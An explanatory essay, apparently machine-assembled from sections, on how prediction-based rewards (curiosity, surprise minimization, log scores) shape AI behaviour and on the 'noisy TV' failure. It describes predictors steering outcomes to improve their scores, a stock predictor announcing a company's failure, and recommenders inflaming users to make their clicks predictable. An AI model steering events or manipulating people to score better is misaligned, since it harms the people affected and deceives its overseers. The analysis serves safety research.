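# What Intrinsic-Reward Failures Imply About Predictive AI Systems That Can Act

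## What are prediction-based rewards, and how can a predictor affect what it predicts?

A prediction-based reward is a training signal that depends on how well or how badly an AI system predicts what it will observe. Researchers have used such rewards to make game-playing agents explore when they had no score to pursue, and more recently to train language models that forecast elections and inflation figures. Predictions can affect bank runs, elections and traffic, but not whether it rains. A predictor that can act has more direct ways of changing what happens, so it can score well on prediction either by learning how the world works or by making the world easier to predict.

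### Reward, policy and surprise

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions by a rule called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. In a video game, the obvious reward is the running score, which researchers call extrinsic because it comes from outside the agent. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own model or internal state, whether or not the agent is succeeding at any outside task.

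Researchers usually add an intrinsic reward because the extrinsic one arrives too rarely. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used a nine-room map from the shooting game Doom, with a reward of +1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. From the farthest room, even a perfect player needs about 350 steps. An agent that acts at random may never find the vest, which leaves it with no reward to learn from. So they added a network that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, used its prediction error as a second reward, and trained the policy to maximize the sum of the two rewards.

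Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, dropped the extrinsic reward altogether in most of their experiments, which covered 54 environments. They define the intrinsic reward as surprise (they write "surprisal"), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what then happened:

surprise = −log p(what happened)

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 50% and the event occurs. With natural logarithms the surprise is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. For an event given 95%, it is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the 95% event fails to occur, the model had given only 5% to what actually happened, and the surprise jumps to about 3.0. (Burda and colleagues in practice used the squared error of the prediction, which corresponds to surprise for a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width.)

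Average surprise matters more than the surprise from any single outcome. A model that correctly gives heads a 50% probability still has a surprise of 0.69 on every toss of a fair coin. A model that correctly gives an event a 95% probability has an average surprise of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.0, or about 0.20. Both models' predictions are perfect, so the difference comes entirely from irreducible uncertainty, the randomness that learning can't remove. An agent can change how much of this randomness it encounters by going somewhere else.

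### Scoring a forecast

The log score is a standard way to grade a forecaster. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is surprise with its sign flipped. For a yes-or-no question with reported probability p, the score is log p if the event occurs and log(1 − p) if it does not. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that developers minimize the negative of this score when they train large language models, so a model learning to predict the next word of a text is training on the log score.

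The log score is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest for honest probabilities, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p, then

expected score = q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), with slope q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q.

The curve bends downward everywhere, so that point is the maximum. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of about −0.61. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the expected score to −0.76, and hedging at 50% lowers it to −0.69.

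The proviso matters because all of this treats q as a fixed number. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) states that honesty is the only optimal response to a strictly proper rule when the predictions don't influence what they predict. If announcing p changes q, the slope gains another term, and the honest report may no longer score best.

A finite amount of training may also fail to produce the answers that a scoring rule makes optimal. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model under five proper scoring rules, with the same data and number of steps. The best answer under every rule is the true probability, but the trained models differed in how closely their stated probabilities matched observed frequencies. The average mismatch was 11 percentage points for the untrained model, about 4 after training on the log score,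 and nearly 10 after training on one of the other rules.

### Oracles, forecasters and world models

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and has no task of acting in the world. The idea comes from research on controlling very capable AI. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles as a possibly safer alternative to unrestricted systems and concluded that they were still potentially dangerous. A chatbot without tools is an everyday approximation. Someone asks it whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it replies.

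A forecaster, such as a weather app that gives a 30% chance of rain, assigns probabilities to future events and receives a score when the events resolve. Turtel and colleagues trained language models that answer questions such as whether the March 2026 report will show that US consumer prices rose at least 4.0% over the year. The training set had 7,076 questions about events that had already resolved. For each question, the model had access only to information from before a cutoff date, gave a probability, and received a reward based on the recorded outcome.

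Such systems now forecast about as well as the best people. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports results from ForecastBench, a benchmark on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The best specialized AI systems scored 68.8, and superforecasters, people picked for their outstanding records, scored 68.9. The comparison is loose, since the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a head-to-head contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from chance. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts AI forecasters level with or ahead of top humans on traditional questions. Accuracy matters here partly because people rarely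 act on a forecast they don't believe.

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, usually given an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes uses in robotics and driving, among many others. A self-driving car might use one to compare what the traffic ahead will do if the car brakes or changes lanes. Other world models generate whole scenes for a person to move around in. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, introduced in October 2026 in *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026), simulates interactive worlds in real time.

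*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, from the agent, which selects the action. Oracle, forecaster and world model are roles more than types of machine. One language model can fill all three, and it can also act once someone connects it to tools.

### How a prediction reaches its target

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the event it is about. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologize" performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace concern about such predictions to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority and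 reach would set off activity that invalidated it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning, where the standard theory had assumed that data come from a fixed source no matter what the model predicts.

A predictor can affect its target in four ways: people read its output and respond, it takes actions itself, it chooses which data to collect, or its outputs become later training data.

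People's responses to a prediction can make it come true or prevent it from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares two kinds of hospital model. A readmission model estimates the chance that a patient will return soon after discharge. A high estimate may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital, so the predicted readmission doesn't happen. A mortality model estimates the chance of death, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. The mortality model then appears accurate and the readmission model appears wrong, even though the readmission model helped the patient. This can happen without anyone trying to manipulate the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends a concert crowd down the same small road, which is then no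 longer the fastest route.

An oracle, a system that only answers questions, also affects the world through its users. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes, its answers inform their decisions and so their actions.

A predictor that can act can affect what it predicts even if no one reads the prediction. Harford quotes the author Carissa Véliz to the effect that the only sure way to know where a person will be tomorrow is to put them there. A lender's software might automatically charge a higher interest rate when it estimates a high risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The link is more direct for a robot or a game-playing agent, because each action helps determine what the agent has to predict next.

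A system can change what its model has to predict by choosing its data, even if it doesn't change the world. In the system that Pathak and colleagues built, the predictive network trains on whatever the policy encounters, so if the policy never leaves one room, the network learns to model only that room. Choosing data is often an advantage, because an agent's own experience makes a world model more accurate in the situations where decisions depend on it, as *Agentic World Modeling* notes. Language-model forecasters can also choose their data, in a more limited way. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes forecasting agents that train on live events, with the negative squared error of the forecast as reward. The training treats their search queries as actions, so they can learn what to look up, although looking up the price of oil, for example, doesn't change it.

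When a developer retrains a model on data from a world the model has already influenced, the model's earlier outputs affect its new training data. A bank that lends only to applicants its model approves will later have repayment records for only those applicants, and it will train its next model on those records. The hospital case is more troubling, because patients whom follow-up care kept well appear in the records as not having come back. A retrained model could therefore rate similar patients as low-risk, and they could lose that care. Repeated retraining sometimes settles on a model that is the best available for the data its own deployment produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data contradicts the model, even where another model would do better.

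They also show where the second way to a good score comes from, by splitting a model's loss (its average error) into two parts:

loss after deployment = loss on the old data + (loss on the new data − loss on the old data)

"New" here means data that arise once the model is in use. The equation is true by definition, but it separates two effects that a single score combines. Reducing the loss on the old data is ordinary learning. Making the bracket negative means shifting the world toward data on which the model has lower loss, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. In an AI system that selects its own outputs, steering means choosing reports or actions because they make outcomes easier to predict or otherwise raise the predictor's score.

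The "because" is essential, since the navigation app changes the traffic but not in order to improve its own record, which gets worse in the concert example. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, between honestly predicting the consequences of actions and making predictions in order to influence outcomes. According to the paper, an honest predictor can even forecast the effects of its own answers without steering. A predictor can have an influence, and know about it, without using it. Only using it requires something in training that would produce that behavior.

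### Two failures

Training in reinforcement learning has sometimes produced behavior of this general sort. An agent whose reward is its own prediction error can get stuck on a source of unlearnable randomness, because the source never stops producing errors and therefore reward. Researchers call such a source a noisy TV. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and had its channel change at random when the agent pressed a button.

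Surprise minimization trains a policy to reach states to which its own model assigns high probability. It has the reverse problem, because the agent takes control of its surroundings to keep them predictable. In *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), agents trained this way learned to keep a simulated humanoid from falling and to escape enemies in a maze, without a reward for either task.

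A log score is the negative of surprise, so a forecaster trained to maximize its log score is mathematically a surprise minimizer. The forecasters that Turtel and colleagues trained could not improve their scores by changing outcomes, because they answered questions about events that were already over. A household robot rewarded for accurate predictions could do so by acting on the things it makes predictions about.

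## What separates being rewarded for good predictions from merely using them?

Suppose a system runs a small market and decides each morning whether to leave it open or close it. An open market has a high-sales day with probability 0.5. A closed one still takes a few online orders, and has a high-sales day with probability 0.05. The system also forecasts sales, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated: it gives 50% when the market is open and 5% when it is closed. Its expected surprise, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is then

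open: −0.5 ln 0.5 − 0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.693

closed: −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 = 0.199

All of this uncertainty is irreducible, so the system can reduce the average surprise only by closing the market. Whether it does depends on how its developers trained it.

| System | What its training rewards | Open | Closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious agent | Surprise | 0.693 | 0.199 | Opens |
| Surprise minimizer | Low surprise | −0.693 | −0.199 | Closes |
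| Sales planner | 10 per high-sales day | 5 | 0.5 | Opens |
| Forecasting model | Low surprise, but training updates only the forecasts | −0.693 | −0.199 | No preference |

The curious agent and the planner both open the market, so that choice doesn't distinguish them. The surprise minimizer and the forecasting model receive identical scores, but only the minimizer closes the market. Separating all four systems takes three tests: whether the reward includes the system's own prediction score, whether the choices that affect the outcome get credit for that score, and over how long a horizon they get credit.

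### Is the prediction score in the reward?

One way to check is to hold the day's sales fixed and vary the probability the model gave them. On a high-sales day, the planner earns 10 whether its model gave high sales a probability of 5% or 95%. The surprise minimizer gets −3.0 in the first case and −0.05 in the second. The planner does use forecasts, opening the market because 0.5 × 10 is more than 0.05 × 10, but accurate forecasts increase its reward only by helping it choose better.

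The planner's model may well have learned from the log score. Many agents combine a world model trained on prediction error alone with a policy trained on task reward, so the distinction depends on which signal trains the agent's choices. Bengio and colleagues propose a strict version of this separation. Training neither rewards nor penalizes their "disinterested" predictor for the outcomes its predictions bring about, and separate code that people can audit weighs the consequences it predicts.

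The curious agent's reward includes its prediction score with the sign reversed, so it opens the market even though it has nothing left to learn there. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a similar result for a machine with an alarm that may never ring. At startup the agent chooses between a mode that reveals whether the alarm will ring and a mode that keeps a display of random digits and colors running. The agent already knows the display's probabilities. When the reward is surprise, the reward the agent expects is the entropy of its own forecast, the same average uncertainty computed above for the market. Every optimal policy therefore chooses the display over finding out about the alarm, no matter how much the agent discounts future reward.

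### Which choices get credit for the score?

The forecasting model's training signal consists of nothing but its prediction score, and it still has no preference about the market. To see why, let *a* be the probability that the system opens the market, and let *p* and *r* be its forecasts of high sales for an open and a closed market. Its expected loss is

L = a × C(0.5, p) + (1 − a) × C(0.05, r)

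where C(q, p) is the expected surprise of forecasting p when the true probability is q. Training can adjust three numbers here. Because the log score is proper, the slopes with respect to *p* and *r* are zero at the true probabilities, so perfect forecasts stay where they are. The slope with respect to *a* is

C(0.5, 0.5) − C(0.05, 0.05) = 0.693 − 0.199 = 0.494

which is not zero. If training adjusts *a* to reduce the loss, it pushes *a* down until the market is always closed. If training rewards surprise, it pushes *a* up. If it adjusts only the forecasts, *a* stays put. Improving the forecasts doesn't make the pressure on *a* go away, and in this example all of the remaining pressure falls on *a* precisely because the forecasts are perfect.

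The same split appears whenever a model's parameters affect its data. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write L(θ₁, θ₂) for the expected loss of a model with parameters θ₁ on the data that arise when a model with parameters θ₂ is in use. A deployed model faces the data that it produces itself, so both arguments equal θ, and the full derivative has two terms:

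dL(θ, θ)/dθ = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log P(z; θ)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one data point z, P(z; θ) is the probability of that data point when the model is in use, and ∇ is the slope with respect to θ. The first term, for fitting the data, measures how the loss would change if the model changed and the data did not. The second, for changing the data, measures how the loss would change if the data shifted toward points on which the model already does well. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) calls them the standard risk gradient and the indirect effect through the distribution shift. They are the small-step version of the split between learning and steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner made for a model's total loss.

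Ordinary supervised training follows only the fitting term. It computes how the loss on each recorded example in a batch would change with the parameters, then adjusts the parameters accordingly. The calculation treats the examples as fixed, even if a different model would have produced different ones.

Izzo and colleagues use a toy loss, θ × z, to show the effect of leaving out the term for changing the data. Suppose the average of z is 2θ + 1, so the data depend on θ. The fitting term is also 2θ + 1, and repeated small updates that use only this term settle where it is zero, at θ = −0.5, with an average loss of zero. The term for changing the data is 2θ. Adding it gives 4θ + 1, which is zero at θ = −0.25, where the average loss is −0.125. In the terminology that Kehrenberg and colleagues survey, the first point is "performatively stable" because the model is the best one for the data it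 brings about. The second is "performatively optimal" because no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model brought about.

Izzo and colleagues regard the absence of this term as a shortcoming and built an algorithm to supply it. That may be reasonable for a bank that wants fewer bad loans, but the same term gives an oracle an incentive to shape events. The algorithm has to compare data from several earlier deployments to estimate how the data respond to the deployed model, so the term is hard to obtain by accident from a single dataset.

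A policy gets that information by trying things. In policy-gradient training, the standard method, the agent samples an action, receives a reward, and makes the action more likely if the reward was better than usual. A surprise minimizer trained this way opens the market on some mornings and closes it on others. Its reward averages −0.693 on open days and −0.199 on closed days, so closing becomes more likely. Training doesn't require a model of why the closed days went better. It uses the results of the agent's own actions to estimate the term for changing the data.

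In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson show that the choice of training method can matter even when the system only announces a probability. Their oracle announces p, the announcement changes the chance of the event, and a proper scoring rule then grades p against what happened. If the developer differentiates the score while treating the observed outcome as given, the update on average contains only the fitting term. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a self-consistent prediction, one that matches the event's chance once announced. If the developer instead uses policy gradients on the same score, the oracle learns to favor announcements that bring about easily predicted events. The same happens with Q-learning, which estimates the score each possible answer earns and picks the highest. Knowing that a developer trained a system with a proper scoring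 rule is therefore not enough to tell whether the system has a reason to steer events.

The term for changing the data can also be zero because the model can't affect the data. For example, Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasters on questions that had already been resolved.

### How far ahead does the credit run?

Suppose now that a decision to close the market takes effect only the next morning and then lasts. An agent that counts only today's surprise gains nothing by closing. Reinforcement learning usually sets the horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward one day ahead by γ, two days ahead by γ², and so on. The advantage of closing for a surprise minimizer is then

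0.494 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.494 × γ / (1 − γ)

This is zero at γ = 0, 0.494 at γ = 0.5 and about 4.4 at γ = 0.9. A longer horizon also makes it worth accepting a bad score now to make the world easier to predict later.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built a small prediction problem in which a learner can accept more error now to reduce error later. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. This false prediction adds a little over 0.25 to the squared error now and removes a source of error later. Ordinary gradient training almost never produced the false prediction, because each update concerned only the error at that step. Some kinds of selection among learners did produce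 it, even with the same loss.

Krueger and colleagues have terms for these cases. An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behavior given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner adopts the behavior. For the market's forecasting model, the incentive to close the market is present but hidden. Closing the market would improve the model's score, but training never credits the model for doing so. Credit and horizon determine whether an incentive is revealed, and a weak learner may fail to pursue even a revealed one.

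Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding a behavior, as Krueger and colleagues point out. A system with no incentive to close the market could still close it by accident, and nothing in its training would correct that. Developers usually want a forecaster to have no preference about such outcomes, but this indifference doesn't protect the market, because the system also has no incentive to keep it open.

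### Incentives to know and incentives to control

Causal influence diagrams can show such incentives before a system is trained. A diagram has nodes for each decision, for the system's utility (what it gains), and for other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Arrows into a decision show what the system observes before choosing. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that an objective can create an incentive to control a variable X as a means to utility if and only if arrows lead from the decision to X and from X to the utility.

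For the market, the relevant arrows are:

forecasting model: market status → sales → score ← forecast

surprise minimizer: opening decision → market status → sales → score

sales planner: opening decision → market status → sales → revenue

The forecasting model decides only what to forecast, and its forecast doesn't affect the market's status. So it has an incentive to know the status, because the best forecast is 50% if the market is open and 5% if it is closed, but no incentive to control it. Control would be valuable to the model in the sense that its average score would improve from −0.693 to −0.199 if someone else closed the market, but the model has no way to exercise that control.

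A variable can also be useful to observe but not to control. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to stay fit. The system can't observe the user's physical activity directly, so it relies on a step count. Observing dirty gym clothes would be useful because they are evidence of exercise that the step counter may have missed. Controlling them would be useless because dirtying the clothes without exercising doesn't make the user fitter. In the diagram, arrows lead from exercise to both dirty clothes and fitness, but no arrow leads from the clothes to fitness.

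Adding an arrow from a prediction to its outcome in a causal diagram can be enough to turn an incentive to know the outcome into an incentive to control it. If customers read the sales forecast and stay home when it is low, the forecast affects sales and therefore its own score, even though the loss function and the network haven't changed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two predictors in this way. In standard supervised learning, the system's answers don't affect the process that produces the correct answers, and after deployment the system keeps acting as if its answers had no effect, even if they do. An online stock-price predictor may instead receive its correct answers after traders have acted on its predictions. It then has an incentive to announce that a company will fail, if enough people would believe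 it.

These diagrams assume a system that chooses optimally for its objective, so they identify incentives that are present, but whether training reveals those incentives depends on credit and horizon. If each update to the stock-price predictor followed only the fitting term, the diagram would still show a route from its answer to its score, and would therefore overstate the danger. Everitt and colleagues list other limits in *Agent Incentives*: the method needs a correct picture of what causes what, and it doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

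The planner's diagram also contains a control incentive, since the planner has a reason to control both the market's status and its sales. Almost any agent with a task has a reason to control something. But no path in the planner's diagram ends in a prediction score. A control incentive alone is therefore weak evidence that a system would seek predictable outcomes.

### An accuracy bonus on top of a task

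The four systems in the table are pure cases. Developers often mix rewards, as Pathak and colleagues did when they added prediction error to a game's own reward, and as some developers of language-model agents now do with bonuses for accurate predictions. Give the planner such a bonus, with a weight λ:

reward = 10 on a high-sales day − λ × surprise

An open market is now worth 5 − 0.693λ and a closed one 0.5 − 0.199λ. The agent opens the market when λ is below 4.5 / 0.494, or about 9.1. With λ = 1, it behaves exactly like the pure planner, even though its reward includes its prediction score and its choices get credit for that score.

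The safety margin in this example comes from the large gap in task reward between opening and closing the market. If the owner could rent out the closed site for 4.2 a day, opening would be ahead by only 0.3 for the pure planner, and a λ slightly above 0.6 would make the agent close the market. A small bonus changes behavior when a predictable option and an unpredictable one earn nearly the same task reward. An agent that faces thousands of choices will meet many such near-ties, so a test on a few tasks where one option is clearly better could miss the effect.

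Sometimes developers want predictable behavior. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) trains agents to reduce their entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next state given what came before. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) trains a policy together with a model of what the policy will observe, so that the agent can act on little new information from its sensors. The resulting policies were more robust than those of earlier methods, but the ones that used very little information often earned less reward on their training task, a tradeoff the paper describes as probably unavoidable. In these designs, the developer adds the incentive to be predictable on purpose and accepts the possible loss of task reward. A forecaster with the same term in its reward would have the same incentive, whether or not anyone had intended it.

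### Predictability as a means

A system can also seek predictable outcomes when its reward includes no prediction score. Suppose the planner can buy perishable stock each evening for 4, and a high-sales day brings in 10 only if the stock is there. With the market open, buying stock every evening earns 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 a day on average. If the planner knew the next day's demand, it would buy only before high-sales days and earn an average of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3 a day. So it would pay up to 2 a day for a survey that revealed demand in advance.

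The planner would not close the market, however. Closing it would make sales easy to predict, but with a 5% chance of high sales, the stock wouldn't be worth buying and the planner would earn nothing. If stock were free, the planner would buy it every evening and earn 5 with or without the survey, so the survey would be worth nothing to it. Predictability is worth only as much to the planner as the better decisions it allows. A surprise minimizer would value the survey equally whether stock was free or expensive, because the survey removes 0.693 nats of surprise either way. This suggests we could tell the two apart in practice by checking whether a system makes something predictable, given the chance, when no decision depends on it.

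Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction in their diagram of a calorie recommender. Upgrading the step counter's software would make the count more accurate, which could help the recommender. The upgrade would affect the user's fitness through the recommender's own decision, so the incentive to upgrade is an incentive for information. Getting the user to exercise more would raise fitness without going through the recommendation, so the incentive to do that is an incentive for direct control.

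A system that seeks predictability only as a means may still change people to get it. The planner would pay just as much for contracts that made customers commit to their shopping days as for a survey that asked about them. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The user becomes more predictable even though the reward contains no prediction score. This is the strongest reason not to treat a "no" on the reward test as proof that a system is safe. The test rules out only direct reward for predictability, and the system may still make people more predictable if that helps it do its task.

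The proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separate model, trained on the user's original preferences, predicts whether that user would have clicked. The recommender is then rewarded for choosing suitable posts, but not for changing the user's opinions. This works only if the separate model accurately represents the original user. If its training data already include the effects of earlier posts, the recommender again has an incentive to change the user's opinions.

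*Mismatched No More* (2021) falls between rewarding good predictions and merely using them. It trains a world model and a policy on one objective, a lower bound on the task reward that the policy will receive. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from ones the model generated, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's predictions look unrealistic. A measure of prediction quality therefore affects the policy's training, but only because an agent that plans with a bad model may badly misjudge the task reward it will receive.

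In the market, that would be a much milder pressure than a reward for low surprise. Expected surprise is the sum of the irreducible uncertainty and a penalty for the mismatch between the forecast and the true probability. A model that forecast the open market at 50% would generate simulated sales days that no classifier could tell from real ones. The policy would therefore have a reason to avoid the open market only until its model learned the true odds.

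## Why do curious agents get stuck on noise, and would a forecaster?

An agent rewarded for prediction error learns to choose actions whose results its world model predicted badly. The model trains on those results, and in most places its error shrinks until the agent gets no more reward there and does better by exploring elsewhere.

Suppose an agent rewarded for surprise is in a room with a door and a television. The door always leads to the same one of eight rooms, while the remote control shows one of eight channels at random. An untrained model gives each possibility a probability of 1/8, so either action initially produces a surprise of ln 8, or about 2.08. If the model learns where the door leads from a single push, the second push gives no reward. Pressing the remote still gives an average reward of 2.08 after a million presses, because 1/8 is already the correct probability for each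 channel.

With a discount factor of 0.99, pressing the remote forever is worth 2.08 / (1 − 0.99), or about 208. The agent would get the same total from a new door at every step forever, but a real building has a limited number of doors, so the agent stays with the television.

### From Schmidhuber to the television in the maze

Schmidhuber had already described both the reward and this objection to it in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). In an earlier design of his, the controller earns reward whenever the world model's expectations don't match reality, so it should get "bored" as the model improves. But in an environment with randomness, he writes, the controller will focus on the inherently unpredictable parts and keep earning reward even though the model can't be expected to improve.

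Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward changes in the model's reliability. A second network learned how large the model's errors usually were in each situation, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate after each new observation. He tested this in a small world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent moved at random. He didn't compare the new reward with the older error reward it was meant to replace, so the experiment shows only that it beats random search.

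Rewarding learning progress then proved hard to scale. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it, so they kept rewarding prediction error and changed what the model had to predict. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict each leaf's position in the next image, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would keep watching indefinitely, even though the leaves don't affect it.

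To keep leaves from affecting the reward, Pathak and colleagues trained a network to infer from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves don't help with that task, so training doesn't push the network to represent them in its features, its internal summary of each image. A separate model predicts the next summary instead of the next image, and the agent is rewarded only for errors in that prediction. In one test, the researchers covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with learned features still reached the goal every time, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had learned the same task without the noise.

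This protection fails when the agent causes the noise. If pressing a button changes the channel, a changed channel is strong evidence that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to include the television.

Burda and colleagues built that case in 2018. Their maze had nine rooms, with a reward of +1 in the room farthest from the start. Without a curiosity bonus, agents never found it in any trial. With one, they typically learned to reach it every time. Adding a television that the agent could switch slowed learning drastically, both with Pathak's features and with features from an untrained random network. Some agents still ended up reaching the goal consistently when training ran long enough. Later retellings tend to drop that detail. Bhaskara, in a post called *Curiosity-Critic*, writes that Burda and colleagues showed such an agent staring at the screen forever, which is what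 the theory predicts for a pure error reward but more than the maze experiment found. (The maze agents also had the +1 to pursue.)

The problem doesn't require a contrived environment, although Burda and colleagues hadn't noticed it in any of their ordinary games. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran an agent rewarded for prediction error on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, with a standard setting that sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. The trained agent moved back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, a randomly repeated step decides which room comes next, so no model can predict the next room. The agent scored 400 points, while an agent with no curiosity bonus scored 2,497.

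A curious agent can get stuck even in an environment with no true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that prediction errors can also stay high because the learning algorithm is weak, the model is too small for the job, or part of the environment is hidden. For example, the order of a shuffled deck is fixed, but an agent that can't see the cards can't predict the next one, so it can get stuck on the deck as it would on a noisy TV.

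*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* proposes avoiding this problem by rewarding the agent for failing to predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network applied to the current image. That output is a deterministic function of the image, so in principle a model can always learn it, and the error is large mainly for unfamiliar images. This agent scored 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge. But a television that keeps showing new pictures also supplies unfamiliar images, and in later tests the agent could get stuck watching such a television.

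### Subtracting the noise

Those later tests come from Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, who kept the error reward and subtracted an estimate of the irreducible part:

reward = squared error − η × σ²

Here σ² is the model's own estimate of the variance of the outcome, and η sets how much of it to subtract. The network learns its prediction and σ² together, by minimizing

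loss = squared error / σ² + log σ²

This leaves out a constant factor and a weight on the second term. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for errors but increases the second term, and the two effects balance when σ² equals the average squared error. On television static, σ² rises until it matches the average squared error, so with η = 1 the reward averages zero.

In small grid mazes, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. The agent with this reward explored almost as well as it did without the noise, while an ordinary agent rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer states. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next frame with an unrelated photograph. The agent with the subtraction beat the alternatives, including random network distillation and Pathak's learned features, but those two methods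 beat it when there were no photographs.

They also found a natural trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and re-enters. An agent with Pathak's features and no access to the score learned to leave and re-enter the maze endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions are also hard to predict. Its score went up because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Judged by score alone, curiosity would have seemed to work, but the car was covering less and less of the maze. Subtracting the noise made the car cover more of the maze and score fewer points.

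The weak point is the estimate of σ². The loss doesn't distinguish errors that more training would remove from errors that it wouldn't, so a transition that is hard to learn can look like noise for a while, and the agent may leave before learning it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that subtracting the estimate leaves only the learnable error, and that the estimate may be unreliable in the unfamiliar situations a curious agent is meant to seek out.

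In the Mario and Space Invaders experiments, η was 2. Once σ² matches the true variance, the average reward on pure noise is therefore σ² − 2σ² = −σ², which gives the agent an incentive to avoid noise instead of merely ignoring it.

### Rewarding improvement

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, return to Schmidhuber's idea with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. The agent retrains its world model at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, learns to predict how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made in a given situation. The reward compares the two versions:

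reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If the previous model's mean squared error was 0.10 and the current model's is 0.05, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. Retraining doesn't change the error on static, so the rewards there average zero, although a single frame may bring a small gain or loss.

Hou and colleagues show that comparing the current model with a single stored earlier model on the same observation can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something, so they use the average instead. Their design also avoids the simpler mistake of measuring improvement on the frame the agent has just trained on. One training step on a frame of static lowers the error on that frame but not on the next, so an agent that made this mistake would register progress in pure noise.

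They first checked the reward without an agent, on pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker's reward took about 400 steps to reach zero and was temporarily higher for the random pairs.

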